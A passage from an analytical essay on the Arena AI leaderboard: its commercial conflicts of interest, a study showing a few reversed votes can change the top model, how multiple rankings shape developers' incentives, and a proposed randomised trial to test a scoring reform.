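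Arena calls itself a neutral third party, in a statement quoted by Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, and Angelopoulos says that users' votes help sustain "a free and independent platform". The company also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, which it says allows anyone to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the calculation, but not whether paying customers get more private tests or more battles, because Arena doesn't publish the private results. It could answer much of the criticism by listing how many private tests and battles each developer received and which developers are customers.

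Replacing Arena wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. Sacra estimates that Design Arena, a rival, had annualised revenue of $60 million in July 2026, mainly from contracts with leading AI laboratories. The laboratories buy private evaluations, preference data and benchmarking for launch day.

### How few votes decide first place

A better ranking rule can't widen the gap between closely matched models. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much each of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models affected the ranking. Reversing three well-chosen votes, or deleting five, changed which model came first.

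The ranking as a whole was much more stable. Random changes to 30 votes barely affected it. Reversing the 30 votes most influential on the overall order lowered its rank correlation with the original to about 0.985, meaning that roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapped places. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried to lift a model so far above its neighbour that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order of their scores.

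A lead that three votes can reverse is negligible, so the result is a stronger argument against announcing a winner than against counting votes. Leads in late 2026 rested on only somewhat more evidence. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead in November would have disappeared if about 40 of its 4,255 votes had gone the other way. People can also manipulate votes, so operators of open voting sites have to watch for it.

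Removing a model can alter the ranking more than changing a few votes. When the researchers deleted the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 others changed rank, one by ten places. Listing retired models is therefore useful, but readers would learn more if the operator also published the ranking with and without them.

### Many rankings instead of one

Developers might be less able to exploit any one ranking's bias if several rankings with different biases mattered equally. In the earlier example of ten chatbot variants, where quality and polish vary equally and chance doesn't affect the votes, choosing the winner on one ranking raises quality by 1.38 points and polish by 0.69. If the developer instead chooses by the average of four rankings, each rewarding a different irrelevant trait as heavily as the first rewarded polish, quality rises by 1.49 points and each of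 the four traits by only 0.19.

Averaging four rankings reduces bias only if their biases are unrelated. If all four reward polish, their average does too. *Feedback Forensics* found largely similar preferences in three collections of judgments, so averaging four voting sites would probably help less than averaging one voting site, one fact-checking system and one measure of completed work.

Developers also don't have to average their results across rankings. If five equally good companies compete on ten unrelated rankings, each has an 89% chance of coming first on at least one. The November page of Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) links to 20 Arena leaderboards and indexes, and it names a different company's model for each of its "Frontier", "Daily Driver" and "Efficient" choices. These labels are useful to a buyer with a limited budget, but they also give Anthropic, Google and OpenAI something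 to advertise.

More rankings may weaken selection while making advertising more misleading. If a company can nearly always find a ranking with its model on top, it has less reason to distort the model for any one ranking, because it can choose a flattering score after training. This benefit disappears if customers, investors and executives still care mainly about one ranking.

### Evidence that a reform worked

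If Arena made the combined ranking of votes and facts its default, the table would change the same day, but that would not show whether developers had begun to build more accurate models. Researchers would need to find that later models made fewer errors on questions that Arena never checks, such as questions about a company's internal documents. They would also have to compare those models with the earlier trend, since OpenAI's models were already becoming more accurate before Arena published the measure.

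A randomised trial would be more convincing. For each planned release, Arena could randomly choose whether to send the developer preference scores or combined scores for all its private variants. Independent testers who didn't know which kind of score the developer had received would then check the released model's accuracy and usefulness. The trial would need about 64 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Arena has ranked 427 text models in about three and a half years, roughly 120 a year, so the trial could take little more than a year if most developers took part.

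A good result in the first year wouldn't refute the sceptics, who expect developers to need time to find the weak points, so the testers would have to repeat the outside checks every year with new questions. If Arena's factual scores kept rising while accuracy elsewhere stood still, and answers contained more and more safe, obvious claims, developers would have learned to exploit the new rule as well. The reformers would have a ranking that stayed reliable while developers optimised for it if accuracy elsewhere kept rising along with Arena's scores.
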